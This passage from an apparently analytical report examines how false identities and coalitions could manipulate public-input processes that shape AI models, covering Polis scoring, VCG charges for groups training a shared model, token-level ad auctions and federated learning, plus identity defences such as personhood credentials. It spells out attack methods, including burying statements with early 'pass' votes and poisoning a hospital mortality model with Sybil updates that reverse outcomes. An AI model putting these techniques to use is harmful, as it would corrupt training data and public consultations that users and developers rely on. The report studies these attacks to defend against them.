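The last two rows show a less obvious tactic, in which a group votes only for its favourite statements and ignores the rest. This halves the score of every other statement while barely lowering the scores of the group's favourites. The tactic matters when organisers select the top-ranked statements, as Anthropic and its partner did.

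All this depends on Polis treating the accounts as a separate group. For that to happen, each account must vote often enough to be counted, the accounts must vote alike on many statements, and their votes must differ enough from everyone else's that three groups fit the votes better than two. Polis also changes the number of groups only after the new number has fit best at least four times in a row. A script could cast the accounts' votes, but whoever runs it can't control how the genuine participants vote.

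An attacker may not need a separate group if each statement has few votes. In Anthropic's project, the 275 surviving statements received at most 139 votes each on average. Suppose one of them had 50 votes from the smaller group, 45 of them in favour, and 90% agreement in the larger group, giving it a score of 0.80. If six extra accounts voted like the smaller group on everything else, so that Polis put them there, but disagreed with this statement, its score would fall to 0.71, below the cut-off. Polis doesn't limit how many statements a participant may vote on, so the same six accounts could do this to many statements.

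The sources discussed here report no such attack on a real Polis conversation; the argument follows from the formula. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses another name for the same score, explains that even one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring well. The designers intended to give real minorities this veto, but the formula cannot distinguish a real minority from 50 accounts with one owner.

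The same organisation acknowledges in *Gaming Polis* that people could manipulate the system in several ways. It considers many of them trivial to detect in the data, and leaves out details to avoid speeding up an arms race. It's probably right about crude attacks, since 50 identical rows of votes would stand out. An attacker could disguise the accounts by adding random votes, but they would then look less like a group and might lose the veto.

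Remesh, another platform for public deliberation, scores a statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group. It usually fixes the groups in advance, for example as Israelis and Palestinians. An attacker can't use extra accounts to create a new group, but can falsely claim that they belong to an existing one. To cut a group's agreement from 70% to 35%, the attacker would have to double its size with accounts that disagree.

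Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object that any single division into groups can miss important disagreements. They take each statement in turn, split the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, and measure how well other statements do on both sides. A statement's final score is its average over all these splits. (Community Notes, which a later section covers, also looks for agreement across opposing camps.)

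Averaging across splits would weaken the veto but not remove it. The 50 accounts could submit a statement that only they approve of. If the organiser scored each split with Polis's product, everything the accounts opposed would get zero on that split. One such split among a hundred would barely change the average, but adding a hundred of them to a hundred others would make them half of it. Blair and colleagues found their measures much more robust than Polis's to missing votes, but false votes are a different problem.

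### Flooding and early votes

People often submit the same idea without meaning to cheat. Small and colleagues note that duplicates become more likely as a conversation grows. If forty near-identical entries had remained in Anthropic's project, they could have become forty principles. If training drew principles at random, the grader would then have applied that idea forty times as often as one with a single entry.

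The organisers avoided this by merging duplicates and counting ideas instead of statements. The 30-vote minimum also reduced repetition, though an account had to meet it only once. But Anthropic isn't sure that removing duplicates was right, because keeping them would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. If twenty people independently ask for honesty, their number may indicate its importance, but after merging they have the same effect as one person.

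Flooding a project with statements can also help an attacker even if none of them are adopted. If the number of statements doubles and people cast the same number of votes, each statement gets half as many votes on average, so a few false votes have more influence on the result. Accidental duplicate statements are well documented, but deliberate flooding of a constitution project is so far only a possibility.

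Early votes matter because they affect what later participants see. Polis shows one statement at a time and picks it by a weighted draw. In the 2021 version that Small and colleagues describe, a statement's weight is

$$\left[P_a\,(1-P_p)\,(1+E)\,\left(1+2^{\,3-N/5}\right)\right]^2.$$

$P_a$ and $P_p$ are the smoothed shares of participants who agree and who pass. $E$ is larger for statements that help place people on the map, and $N$ is the number of votes so far. The last factor starts at 9 and falls towards 1, which gives new statements a chance to be seen.

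Suppose two statements have the same $E$ and ten votes each. The first gets six agreements, two disagreements and two passes from ordinary participants. The second gets ten passes from accounts with one owner. The second statement's $P_a$ is 1/12, compared with 7/12 for the first, and its $1-P_p$ is 1/12, compared with 9/12, so after squaring its weight is nearly 4,000 times smaller. Polis may still show any accepted statement to anyone at any time, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* stresses, but the second statement would rarely appear.

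With its ten passes, the statement could hardly recover if it received few further votes. Because of smoothing, even a new statement needs at least five votes from each of two groups, all in favour, to exceed the cut-off of 0.723. Passing does more to bury a statement than disagreeing does, although it looks less hostile.

This attack is also deduced from the formula, and nobody seems to have tried it in public. But even in honest conversations, statements submitted early collect a disproportionate share of the votes, according to Small and colleagues. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* discusses a partial remedy, which is to stop accepting statements halfway through so that people have time to vote on the last ones. This remedy would not stop accounts from arriving in the first hour and voting "pass" on every rival statement.

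### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. The process did not include public statements. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all had to read English.

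A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI used two methods to find possible changes to the document. In the automated method, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them.

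OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, weighing the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the participants hadn't considered, such as mass political manipulation. They adopted some changes, postponed others and set the rest aside. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

This design removes several of Polis's vulnerabilities. Nobody can flood the process with statements, and a small bloc has no veto because OpenAI doesn't divide people into opinion groups. A coalition could still agree on how to rank certain kinds of answers and submit matching explanations. The automated method searches for patterns of disagreement with the Model Spec, so it might well pick up the coalition's. But the members would first have to get into the sample and then persuade the reviewers.

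In a follow-up based on the same prompts, OpenAI asked participants to rate criteria for what an answer should contain, from −10 to 10. Participants could write their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so false accounts couldn't vote them up. People can exaggerate their ratings, as labelers could in the earlier examples with feature weights.

The large developers' public-input work in 2026 has also been advisory. In March, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in collective alignment and similar ways for the public to give feedback. In June, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of Anthropic Public Record, a series of opinion surveys. Nearly 52,000 Americans answered in November and December 2025, and 64% named job loss among their fears about AI. The respondents didn't propose rules or vote on them. Fifty false respondents would be about 0.1% of that sample, so they could change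 the results only slightly, and the results aren't binding.

Anthropic's staff still write its constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists several Claude models as co-authors and thanks outside reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that the earlier version was a short list of principles, while the new one is a long explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. The public can vote on a list one entry at a time, but it's harder to see how a vote could produce a connected argument, so future public input may consist mostly of comments that staff interpret.

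### Lobbying the editors

People who want to manipulate the result have less need for false accounts when editors have more freedom to drop or combine statements. In Anthropic's project, an editor could have changed the outcome by calling a statement irrelevant, or by merging it with others in a way that blurred its meaning. The organisers combined three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle, for example. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on benevolent moderators.

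Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports that anyone lobbied the editors of its public-input project, but developers do face pressure over their models' values. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) describes growing interest from the US government, which has used executive orders and procurement rules. A government that buys AI services can offer a developer more than any group of participants can, and it can act openly, without false identities.

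As safeguards, Anthropic and its partner set the moderation criteria beforehand, had two or three people work independently on some of the editing, and published the data. Outsiders can compare the original statements with the final principles and recompute the scores. OpenAI also released its participants' responses, but outsiders can't reproduce its internal review. They would need the reviewers' reasons for each rejected proposal to judge whether it was rejected because of evidence or pressure. An analysis in Lawfare makes the broader criticism that a handful of employees at each company decide how its models should behave, through opaque internal processes.

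### Open invitation or recruited panel

Both companies recruited their participants, which makes false accounts much less useful. If a recruiter draws 1,000 people at random from a pool of a million, an attacker would need 50,000 accounts in the pool to expect 50 places, whereas 50 accounts would be enough in a process open to everyone. Recruitment gives less protection if the recruiter fills the places with whoever responds first, because an attacker's script can respond faster than most people.

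A panel also protects against coalitions, because a forum's members can all go to an open website but can't arrange to be drawn for a panel. Anthropic considered recruiting people through social media advertisements, its own contacts, or groups such as Black in AI, whose members would be asked to invite others. Any of these would have made it easier for people who already knew each other to take part together.

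The drawback is that everyone has to trust the recruiter. A dishonest recruiter can invent participants, as Op4G did, and even an honest one may pass on answers that respondents got from an AI (covered in a later section). The public cannot easily check the recruiter's work, because the organisers have good reasons to keep participants anonymous. Huang, Liao and colleagues collected no names and identified people only by random numbers.

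Panels also keep out volunteers, including those with the most at stake. Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, which used Polis, accepted them. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers directly and advertised to the public on Facebook. Nearly 2,000 people took part, of whom 1,238 voted often enough to be counted. A random sample of that size would have contained few drivers of either kind. The two camps still agreed on points such as compulsory liability insurance.

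In an open process, it is legitimate for one side to turn up in large numbers. The Computational Democracy Project calls such turnout extremely valuable, because organisers may know less about that side's views than they think. By that standard, 50 taxi drivers can legitimately coordinate their votes, but one driver can't legitimately vote from 50 accounts.

Huang, Liao and colleagues defend their method with the philosopher Iason Gabriel's idea that a fair procedure gives no party an arbitrary advantage. They note that all their participants could vote and express their views equally. False accounts would destroy that equality. But a panel gives an equal say only to the people the recruiter selects. Anthropic's screening excluded people who hadn't followed the news about AI, and OpenAI's English requirement excluded most of the world, although its models serve many of those people.

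An organiser could let anyone propose statements but have a random panel vote on them. Taxi drivers could then put their concerns on the agenda without deciding the result. False accounts couldn't form a voting group or bury a rival statement with early passes, but they could still flood the list of proposals, so somebody would have to merge duplicates.

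## Several organisations training one model

When organisations train a shared model, each one represents many people. A hospital might submit a reward model fitted to its doctors' judgments and state how many doctors it represents. It can lie about what its doctors want or how many there are, and it can register more than once.

### Reporting preferences and size

Sun and colleagues treat this as a game between a model provider and several groups. Everyone in a group has the same preferences. Group $i$ reports a reward model and a size $w_i$, and the provider trains the model $\pi$ that maximises

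$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(\pi)-D(\pi,\pi_0).$$

Here $v_i(\pi)$ is the average reward that group $i$'s reward model gives to $\pi$'s answers, and $D$ is the penalty for diverging from the initial model $\pi_0$. Rewards can't be negative, and each reward model's highest reward must be 1 (in another version, its rewards must add up to 1). This prevents a group from multiplying all its rewards by ten, but the group can still claim ten times as many members.

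If the provider charges nothing, a group usually gains by lying about its preferences. Suppose a group with one member values three answers at 1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the other groups are indifferent. The initial model writes all three equally often, and the usual penalty from the opening section has a strength of 0.5. If the group is honest, its average reward is 0.79. If it reports 0 instead of 0.3 for its least favourite answer, the model writes that answer less often and the group's average reward rises to 0.83.

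Sun and colleagues proved that this trick works whatever the other groups report, provided that the group isn't indifferent and gives every answer a reward above zero. If the lowest reward is zero, the group needs a different lie. For that case, they proved only that some lie benefits the group under a certain condition, which they argue is very likely to hold.

### A charge that makes honesty pay

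The remedy is a version of VCG. Let $W_{-i}$ be the other groups' total value minus the penalty, and let $\pi_{-i}$ be the model that the provider would have trained without group $i$. The group pays

$$p_i=W_{-i}(\pi_{-i})-W_{-i}(\pi).$$

Nothing group $i$ reports affects the term $W_{-i}(\pi_{-i})$. The rest of the group's payoff is its own value plus $W_{-i}(\pi)$, and the provider maximises this sum if the group reports honestly. Lying about preferences or size can only make the provider maximise something else, so it can't leave the group better off. An honest group also does at least as well as if it had stayed out and used the others' model for free.

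This charge is close to unique. With the usual penalty, any other charge that makes honesty optimal must equal this one plus an amount that the group's own report can't affect. If the provider never pays a group to take part, that amount can't be negative. If honest groups must never end up with a loss, the amount must be almost zero in some situations. A provider therefore can't count on these charges to cover the cost of training.

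In practice, the provider only has estimates of the groups' reward models. If each estimate is off by at most $\epsilon$ for any answer, a group of size $w$ can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its preferences. The charge also requires an objective that adds up the groups' values, so it doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the worst-off group.

### Tests with a real language model

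Sun and colleagues tested the charge on Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the first task, a group that wanted harmless answers shared an assistant with a group that wanted funny ones. In the second, one group wanted faithful summaries of Reddit posts and the other wanted good ones. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To reduce computation, the researchers trained one model for each reward model, blended the two in various proportions and chose the best blend.

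One group then either overstated its size or exaggerated how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Either lie produced a model the group liked better, but once the charge applied, the group did best by reporting honestly in every case.

A further test had three groups, of sizes 4, 5 and 3, that valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. The group of 4 got these results:

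| Size it claimed | Its value before the charge | Its gain after the charge | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Without a charge, the group would have done best by tripling its size, at the others' expense.

Calculating the charge takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to find out what it would have trained without each group. With ten groups, that means ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can pick each $\pi_{-i}$ from the intermediate versions it saved during the main run. This needs no extra training, but a group's report affects those versions, so honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best strategy. Or the provider can do a short training run without each group. This preserves the guarantee, but some charges may be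 negative, in which case the provider would owe those groups money.

### Registering twice

The guarantee covers one group that misreports while the other reports stay fixed. Sun and colleagues don't consider groups that register twice or coordinate with each other, but their formula can be applied to both cases. The following example, which isn't from their paper, ignores the penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

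Two hospitals, North and South, must share either model A or model B. North has 6 members, who each value A at 1 and B at 0. South has 4 members, who each value B at 1 and A at 0.

| South registers as | Total for A | Total for B | Choice | South pays | South's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 4 (honest) | 6 | 4 | A | 0 | 0 |
| One group of 7 | 6 | 7 | B | 6 | −2 |
| Two groups of 7 | 6 | 14 | B | 0 | 4 |
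| Three groups of 4 | 6 | 12 | B | 0 | 4 |

If South exaggerates under one name, it pays 6 for something worth 4 to it. If it registers as two groups of 7, neither is pivotal, as in Ann's earlier trick with two names, so South pays nothing and the total value falls from 6 to 4. A limit on the size of each group doesn't help much, since every registration in the last row states South's true size.

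The penalty weakens the trick only slightly. Suppose the initial model writes two kinds of answer, A and B, equally often, and the penalty has a strength of 1. The trained model then writes a mixture of A and B, and every group has some effect on the mixture. South gains 0.12 if it is honest, loses 0.88 if it enters as one group of 7, and gains 3.38 if it enters as two groups of 7. The two groups pay 0.62 in total, and a third group of 7 would reduce the total payment to about 0.001.

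Two real hospitals can do the same. Suppose South is two independent hospitals with 2 members each, and both claim 7. B wins, neither pays, and each gains 2. As with losing bidders who collude, they have to trust each other. If one of them reports its true size, B still wins, by 9 to 6, but the hospital that claimed 7 is now pivotal and pays 4 for a model worth 2 to it.

VCG's charge for a shared decision is also called the Clarke tax, after Edward Clarke, who wrote about the pricing of public goods in 1971. Laffont and Martimort's defence, described earlier, relies on coalition members lacking information about each other. It wouldn't stop South, because South owns both registrations and nothing about either is hidden from it.

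### Auctions for influence over a text

Advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's answers also have conflicting preferences over one output, and charging them is normal. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) designed an auction that runs as the text is written. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a single bid. For every token (a word or part of a word), the auction averages the probabilities from the advertisers' models, weighted by their bids.

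In one example, an airline and a hotel share an advertisement for holidays in Hawaii. Suppose the airline's model would choose "fly" as the next word 80% of the time, and the hotel's model would choose it 20% of the time. If each bids 1, "fly" appears 50% of the time.

The payment adapts the second-price auction. With the random draw that selects the token held fixed, raising the airline's bid from zero can change the token only once, from one the airline wanted to appear less often to one it wanted to appear more often. If the airline bids enough to cause the change, it pays the lowest bid that would have done so. Otherwise it pays nothing. In the example with "fly", its average payment is about 0.116 per token.

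This rule isn't false-name-proof either. If the airline enters two copies of its model and bids 0.5 with each, the text follows the same probabilities, but under the payment formula the airline's average total payment falls to 0.045. With ten copies bidding 0.1 each, it falls to 0.008.

Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer knows each advertiser's true model, because they find it implausible that an advertiser could profit by distorting one. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken disagree in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024). They say the auction is easy to manipulate without that assumption. The airline could submit a model that always writes "fly" at this point and bid only 0.6. The word would still appear 50% of the time, but the airline would pay 0.076 instead of 0.116. They also object that an advertiser may pay for most of a sentence before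 a later word, such as "not", reverses its meaning.

Their alternative, MOSAIC, sells influence over whole replies:

1. A language model writes several candidate replies to the user's question. It has short descriptions of the advertisers, so some candidates mention them.
2. Each advertiser reports how much it values each candidate.
3. The auction draws one candidate at random. A candidate's chance rises with the advertisers' total value for it and with how likely an ordinary, advertising-free model would be to write it.
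4. Each advertiser pays an amount that makes honest reporting its best strategy.

VCG's guarantee holds only if the organiser finds the exact best outcome, which Soumalias and colleagues consider infeasible for a language model. The same objection applies to the training game of Sun and colleagues, since real training only approximates the best model. With MOSAIC's payments, honest reporting is optimal however few candidate replies are generated. In tests with 50 questions and two invented advertisers per question, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the estimated ideal.

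Soumalias and colleagues also adjusted the payments so that an advertiser with no interest in any of the replies, who could otherwise profit just by taking part, gains nothing by joining. The adjustment makes an extra name worthless if it reports no values, but it doesn't stop advertisers from exaggerating under extra names. An advertiser's gain under MOSAIC has the same formula as a group's gain in the training game with the usual penalty, except that it covers only the candidate replies. If A and B are two equally likely candidates, and one advertiser values A at 6 while another values B at 4, the second advertiser's gains are the same as South's: 0.12 from reporting honestly and 3.38 from reporting a value of 7 under each of two names.

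### Robust averaging instead of charges

Organisations may not want to pay each other for influence. In federated learning, each participant keeps its data private, trains a copy of the shared model on it, and sends the result, called an update, to a server that averages the updates. The server usually weights each update by the amount of data the participant says it has, so a participant can gain influence by overstating that amount, as in the training game.

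Computer scientists use the term "Byzantine" for a participant that may send anything, and they have developed rules for combining updates that limit the damage such a participant can do. The median takes the middle value of each model parameter, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours. These rules need no payments, but they assume that most participants are honest.

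Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested what happens when Sybil identities break that assumption in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which together trained a small model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Sybils joined from the tenth round of training. In one experiment, the Sybils trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, so that deaths counted as survivals.

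The table gives the chance that the final model ranked a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Method | 5 Sybils, 10 hospitals | 10 Sybils, 10 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Identity check, then ordinary average | 0.87 | 0.87 |

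The median, the trimmed mean and Krum worked well when Sybils made up a third of the participants. When Sybils made up half, these three robust rules did worse than the ordinary average, and all four methods produced models that mostly ranked patients the wrong way round. The robust rules also failed at half when every Sybil sent the same random update. Krum still worked when the Sybils sent different random updates, because these were too far apart to form a cluster.

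FoolsGold reduces the weight of participants whose updates resemble each other, because Sybils with one owner are expected to behave alike. When all the Sybils sent identical updates, it kept the score at 0.89, even with 15 Sybils and ten hospitals. The researchers then added separate random noise to each Sybil's update. This made the Sybils' updates less alike than those of the honest hospitals, which were learning the same task, so FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight instead. Five Sybils started with a third of the weight and had all of it within 16 rounds, and the final score was 0.46.

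These methods would be harder to use for preferences. A record of a patient's death is either right or wrong, and the researchers could measure the damage against real outcomes. But a children's hospital that submits an unusual reward model may have different needs. The median would tend to ignore that hospital, and FoolsGold would penalise the others for agreeing with each other. A median that counts each hospital once also ignores size, so three small hospitals can outvote two large ones.

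### Verifying organisations

The identity check in the last row of the table is based on who sends an update, not on what the update contains. A licensing board or similar authority first verifies each hospital and issues it a digital credential. A registry on a blockchain then accepts updates only from hospitals with valid credentials. In the experiments, the registry rejected all 15,785 attempts by Sybils to submit an update, and the check added about 1% to training time on a local test network. If all the hospitals trust whoever runs the server, ordinary digital certificates can keep Sybils out just as well with less overhead. A blockchain has the advantage of letting members see for themselves who was admitted.

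Tertulino and colleagues assume that the authority is honest. If it issues credentials to hospitals that don't exist, Sybils can enter again, although the registry would publicly record each admission. The check also doesn't stop a real hospital from cheating. The average score fell to 0.75 when the largest hospital reversed its own outcomes, and to 0.41 when the two largest did. Combining the identity check with the median kept the score at 0.89 in both cases, because the dishonest hospitals were then a minority of those admitted.

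Organisations are generally easier to verify than members of the public. There are fewer of them, and many have licences, entries in a company register and published accounts. They also sign contracts, which can require them to prove their size, disclose their owners and pay damages for a false registration.

Counting organisations is harder than confirming that they exist. A chain that owns ten licensed hospitals can obtain ten genuine credentials. It may be reasonable to count the hospitals as ten participants if each hospital's doctors decide what to report, but the chain is a single participant if its head office writes all ten reports. The same question arises with the departments of one company.

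Even if the provider verifies every group's size, the charge in the training game still depends on how an organisation divides itself up. In the example of the two hospitals, again without the penalty, North honestly reports 6 members and gets model A:

| North registers as | Charge per group | Total charge |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Two groups of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Three groups of 2 | 0 | 0 |

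North reports its size and preferences truthfully in every row, and its groups could be real departments. Verifying sizes does prevent South's takeover, because South's groups could then claim at most 4 members in total.

If the provider knows that several groups have the same owner, it can calculate one charge for all of them from what would have happened if they had all been absent. North would then pay 4 however it divided itself. South's two false groups of 7 would together pay 6, so registering twice would be as unprofitable as exaggerating under one name. The provider would need a rule about what counts as common ownership, since a company might own 40% of one participant and appoint the managers of another. The method also doesn't cover independent organisations that coordinate, because no ownership record would connect them.

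So far, the evidence comes from theory and simulations. Even the ten hospitals in the federated learning study were artificial divisions of one hospital system's records. The NVIDIA coalition described in the opening section consists of real organisations, but its announcement didn't mention pooling reward models or how the members would settle disagreements about the model's behaviour.

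## Making identities scarce: proof of personhood, recruitment and detection

An attack with false names doesn't pay if the identities cost more than the change is worth to the attacker. If the attack needs $k$ identities at a price of $c$ each, and the change is worth $V$, the defence holds when

$$kc>V.$$

Caps on each account, and voting rules that give extra votes little effect, raise $k$. Identity checks raise $c$.

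Extra accounts can be very cheap. Many online services verify new users by texting them a code, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want more accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan.

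In the earlier example with false financial news, an attacker could change a small model's choices with ten accounts. Those accounts would cost $2.60 at the American price and $49.30 at the Japanese one. Suppose a model with 100 million users were equally easy to influence, and the false news earned the attacker a tenth of a cent per user. The change would be worth $100,000, so each account would have to cost more than $10,000 to make the attack unprofitable. Even if the attacker expected only one attempt in a hundred to work, the break-even price would be $100 per account.

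The condition gives weak protection in such cases because $V$ grows with the number of people who use the model, while $k$ depends on how many ratings bear on the question, and that number may not grow. Honest participants also pay $c$, and few of them would pay $100 to say which of two answers they prefer. A good check therefore makes a second identity expensive while keeping a person's first one cheap.

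### Phone numbers, fees and deposits

Phone checks do badly by that standard, because a second number costs about as much as the first. One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so vendors can spread its cost over many sales. Some of what they sell doesn't work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another, largely because many platforms block virtual numbers. Regulation can also raise the price. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to photo ID rules and expensive SIM cards.

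Fees have the same flaw as phone checks. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, add that fees burden people with low incomes most and don't stop the most profitable abuse. A deposit is less of a burden because honest participants get it back. But the organiser can fairly keep a deposit only after showing that the account is false, and an unusual opinion doesn't prove that.

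An organiser can also limit what a new account may do until it has built up a record. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the drawbacks of this approach. As *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises their result, when new names are easy to create, everyone has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. A patient attacker can also prepare for the limits by opening accounts months in advance.

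*TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes Human Passport, which combines several weak signals of personhood, such as activity on other websites, biometrics and vouching by other users. An attacker has to fake or buy enough of these signals for each extra identity.

### Government identity

Most people have only one tax number, so a check against government records can make a second identity much harder to get than the first. Many websites don't check those records and instead ask for a selfie with a driving licence. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can produce realistic fakes of these photos. Attackers can also buy photos of real people holding up their passports, or avoid the check by buying accounts that have already passed it. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a wholesaler selling TikTok accounts, some labelled as having passed China's real-name check.

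Identity checks require honest users to hand over their name, face and document details just to give an opinion about a chatbot, and they exclude people without documents. Whoever collects the data also takes on a legal risk. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the identity company Yoti withdrew its app from Spanish app stores after a €950,000 fine over biometric data, though an appeal could bring the app back.

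### World ID

World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, checks a person's body instead of their documents. A user looks into a spherical camera called the Orb, which photographs their eyes and face. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and checks whether the same person has registered before. If not, the user gets a credential on their phone. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with a passkey, which can show that someone controls a device, but not that a thousand accounts belong to a thousand people.

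Visiting an Orb takes an honest user some time, if there is one nearby. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A developer that accepted only World ID would therefore exclude almost everyone. In October the company released its app in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that users still need an Orb to prove they are human.

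Worldcoin's proof of personhood can fail at registration or afterwards. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* covered allegations, made before the project's 2023 launch, that fraudsters were buying iris scans to register with. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes the company describing the Orb visit as a one-time process. The Orb therefore can't check who uses the credential later.

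The Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University warns that people can't replace a leaked iris code as they would a password. The World ID project has also clashed with data regulators in several countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the project, so if an OpenAI public consultation relied on World ID, its gatekeeper would have close ties to the developer.

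### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a distinct real person without showing which one. Adler and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, set two requirements. An issuer may give each person only one credential, and nobody may be able to trace what the holder does with it, even if the issuer and the websites share their data. In a public consultation, it could work like this:

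1. Ann shows an issuer that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, for example by visiting an office or giving her tax number.
2. The issuer puts a credential on her phone.
3. When Ann joins the consultation, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the organiser she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The organiser sees a pseudonym that is specific to this consultation. If Ann tries to join again, the same pseudonym appears and the organiser turns her away. Another organiser would see a different pseudonym and couldn't connect the two.

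The credential design relies on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or break strong cryptography, both of which Adler and colleagues considered beyond AI in 2024. Credentials also expire or require holders to prove themselves again periodically, which limits how long a stolen or sold one stays useful.

The limit is one credential per person per issuer. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that people have a choice and no single institution controls access. But suppose an organiser accepts three issuers in the vote of 73 to 27. If every supporter of B enrols with all three and every supporter of A enrols with only one, B wins by 81 to 73. To guarantee one vote per person, the organiser must either choose a single issuer, which can then decide who takes part, or find a way to match people across issuers without identifying them.

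Technical work has continued since 2024. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a cryptographic framework for proof of personhood and the European Union's age verification blueprint, which reached version 1.1.0 in September 2026. But an age check only has to show that a user is old enough, not that two users are different people. *TwoStepDemocracy* notes that proof of personhood was still not used on a large scale in June 2026.

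A simpler method is to hand out tokens at gatherings that all take place at the same time. Each person can collect only one, because nobody can attend two gatherings at once. This meets Douceur's requirement that all the tests happen simultaneously. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes Encointer, a cryptocurrency that admits users at physical gatherings. Honest people have to travel to a gathering, though, and most would not do that just to rate a chatbot.

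### Invitation by lot

An organiser can also invite people at random instead of letting them sign up. If it draws home addresses from an official list and sends each a single-use code by post, creating extra online accounts doesn't get an attacker more invitations. If 20,000 of 100 million addresses are invited, an attacker who can collect post at 50 of the 100 million can expect 0.01 invitations on average. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, considers address-based samples probably immune to fake AI respondents, and open enrolment most at risk.

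Drawing participants from a list of addresses helps protect against false identities because an attacker can't easily add addresses to the list. Drawing them from a commercial panel that anyone can join helps much less.

Even with a sound list, letters reach households rather than individuals and miss people without a fixed address. Many recipients won't reply, and those who do may differ from those who don't. An invited person can also pass the code to somebody else or let a chatbot answer.

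### Links between accounts

Some methods look for fake accounts in a social network without asking for documents. Anyone can create a thousand accounts and link them to each other, but a link to an honest person requires that person's consent. If honest people rarely accept strangers, few links, called attack edges, connect the fake accounts to the honest ones.

SybilGuard, introduced in 2006, uses random walks along the links between accounts. A fairly short walk from an honest account will probably stay among honest accounts, because few links lead from honest accounts to fake ones. Roughly speaking, an honest account accepts another if walks from the two meet. With $n$ honest accounts, at most on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$ fakes get in per attack edge. SybilLimit, its 2008 successor, reduced this limit to the order of $\log n$. For a million honest accounts, ignoring constant factors,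 the limit falls from about 14,000 fakes per attack edge to about 14.

SumUp (2009) limits votes instead of accounts. It treats votes as a flow through the network towards a trusted collector, and most links can carry only one vote. If a thousand fake accounts share three attack edges (links to real users), only about three of their votes get through.

These methods need a trusted starting point. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a rule based only on the pattern of links can't resist Sybils, because an attacker could copy the whole honest network and the links alone wouldn't distinguish the copy from the original.

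They also assume that honest accounts are well connected to each other and that attack edges are rare, but both assumptions can fail. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work by Grant Schoenebeck and colleagues, who showed that attacks at the periphery of a network defeat methods of this kind. Honest people there may have few links to the rest, so they can look much like fakes. In a 2011 study of the Chinese social network Renren, Zhi Yang and colleagues found that known fake accounts mixed with ordinary users instead of forming tight clusters.

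Most preference projects have no social network to examine, but an organiser could ask participants to vouch for each other. Duniter, software for cryptocurrencies that pay members a kind of basic income, has members certify each other under rules about the timing and pattern of certifications. But vouching excludes people who don't know any members and reveals who knows whom. It also wouldn't stop the 30 forum members recruited to pick B, who are real people and may have plenty of honest friends to vouch for them.

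### AI respondents

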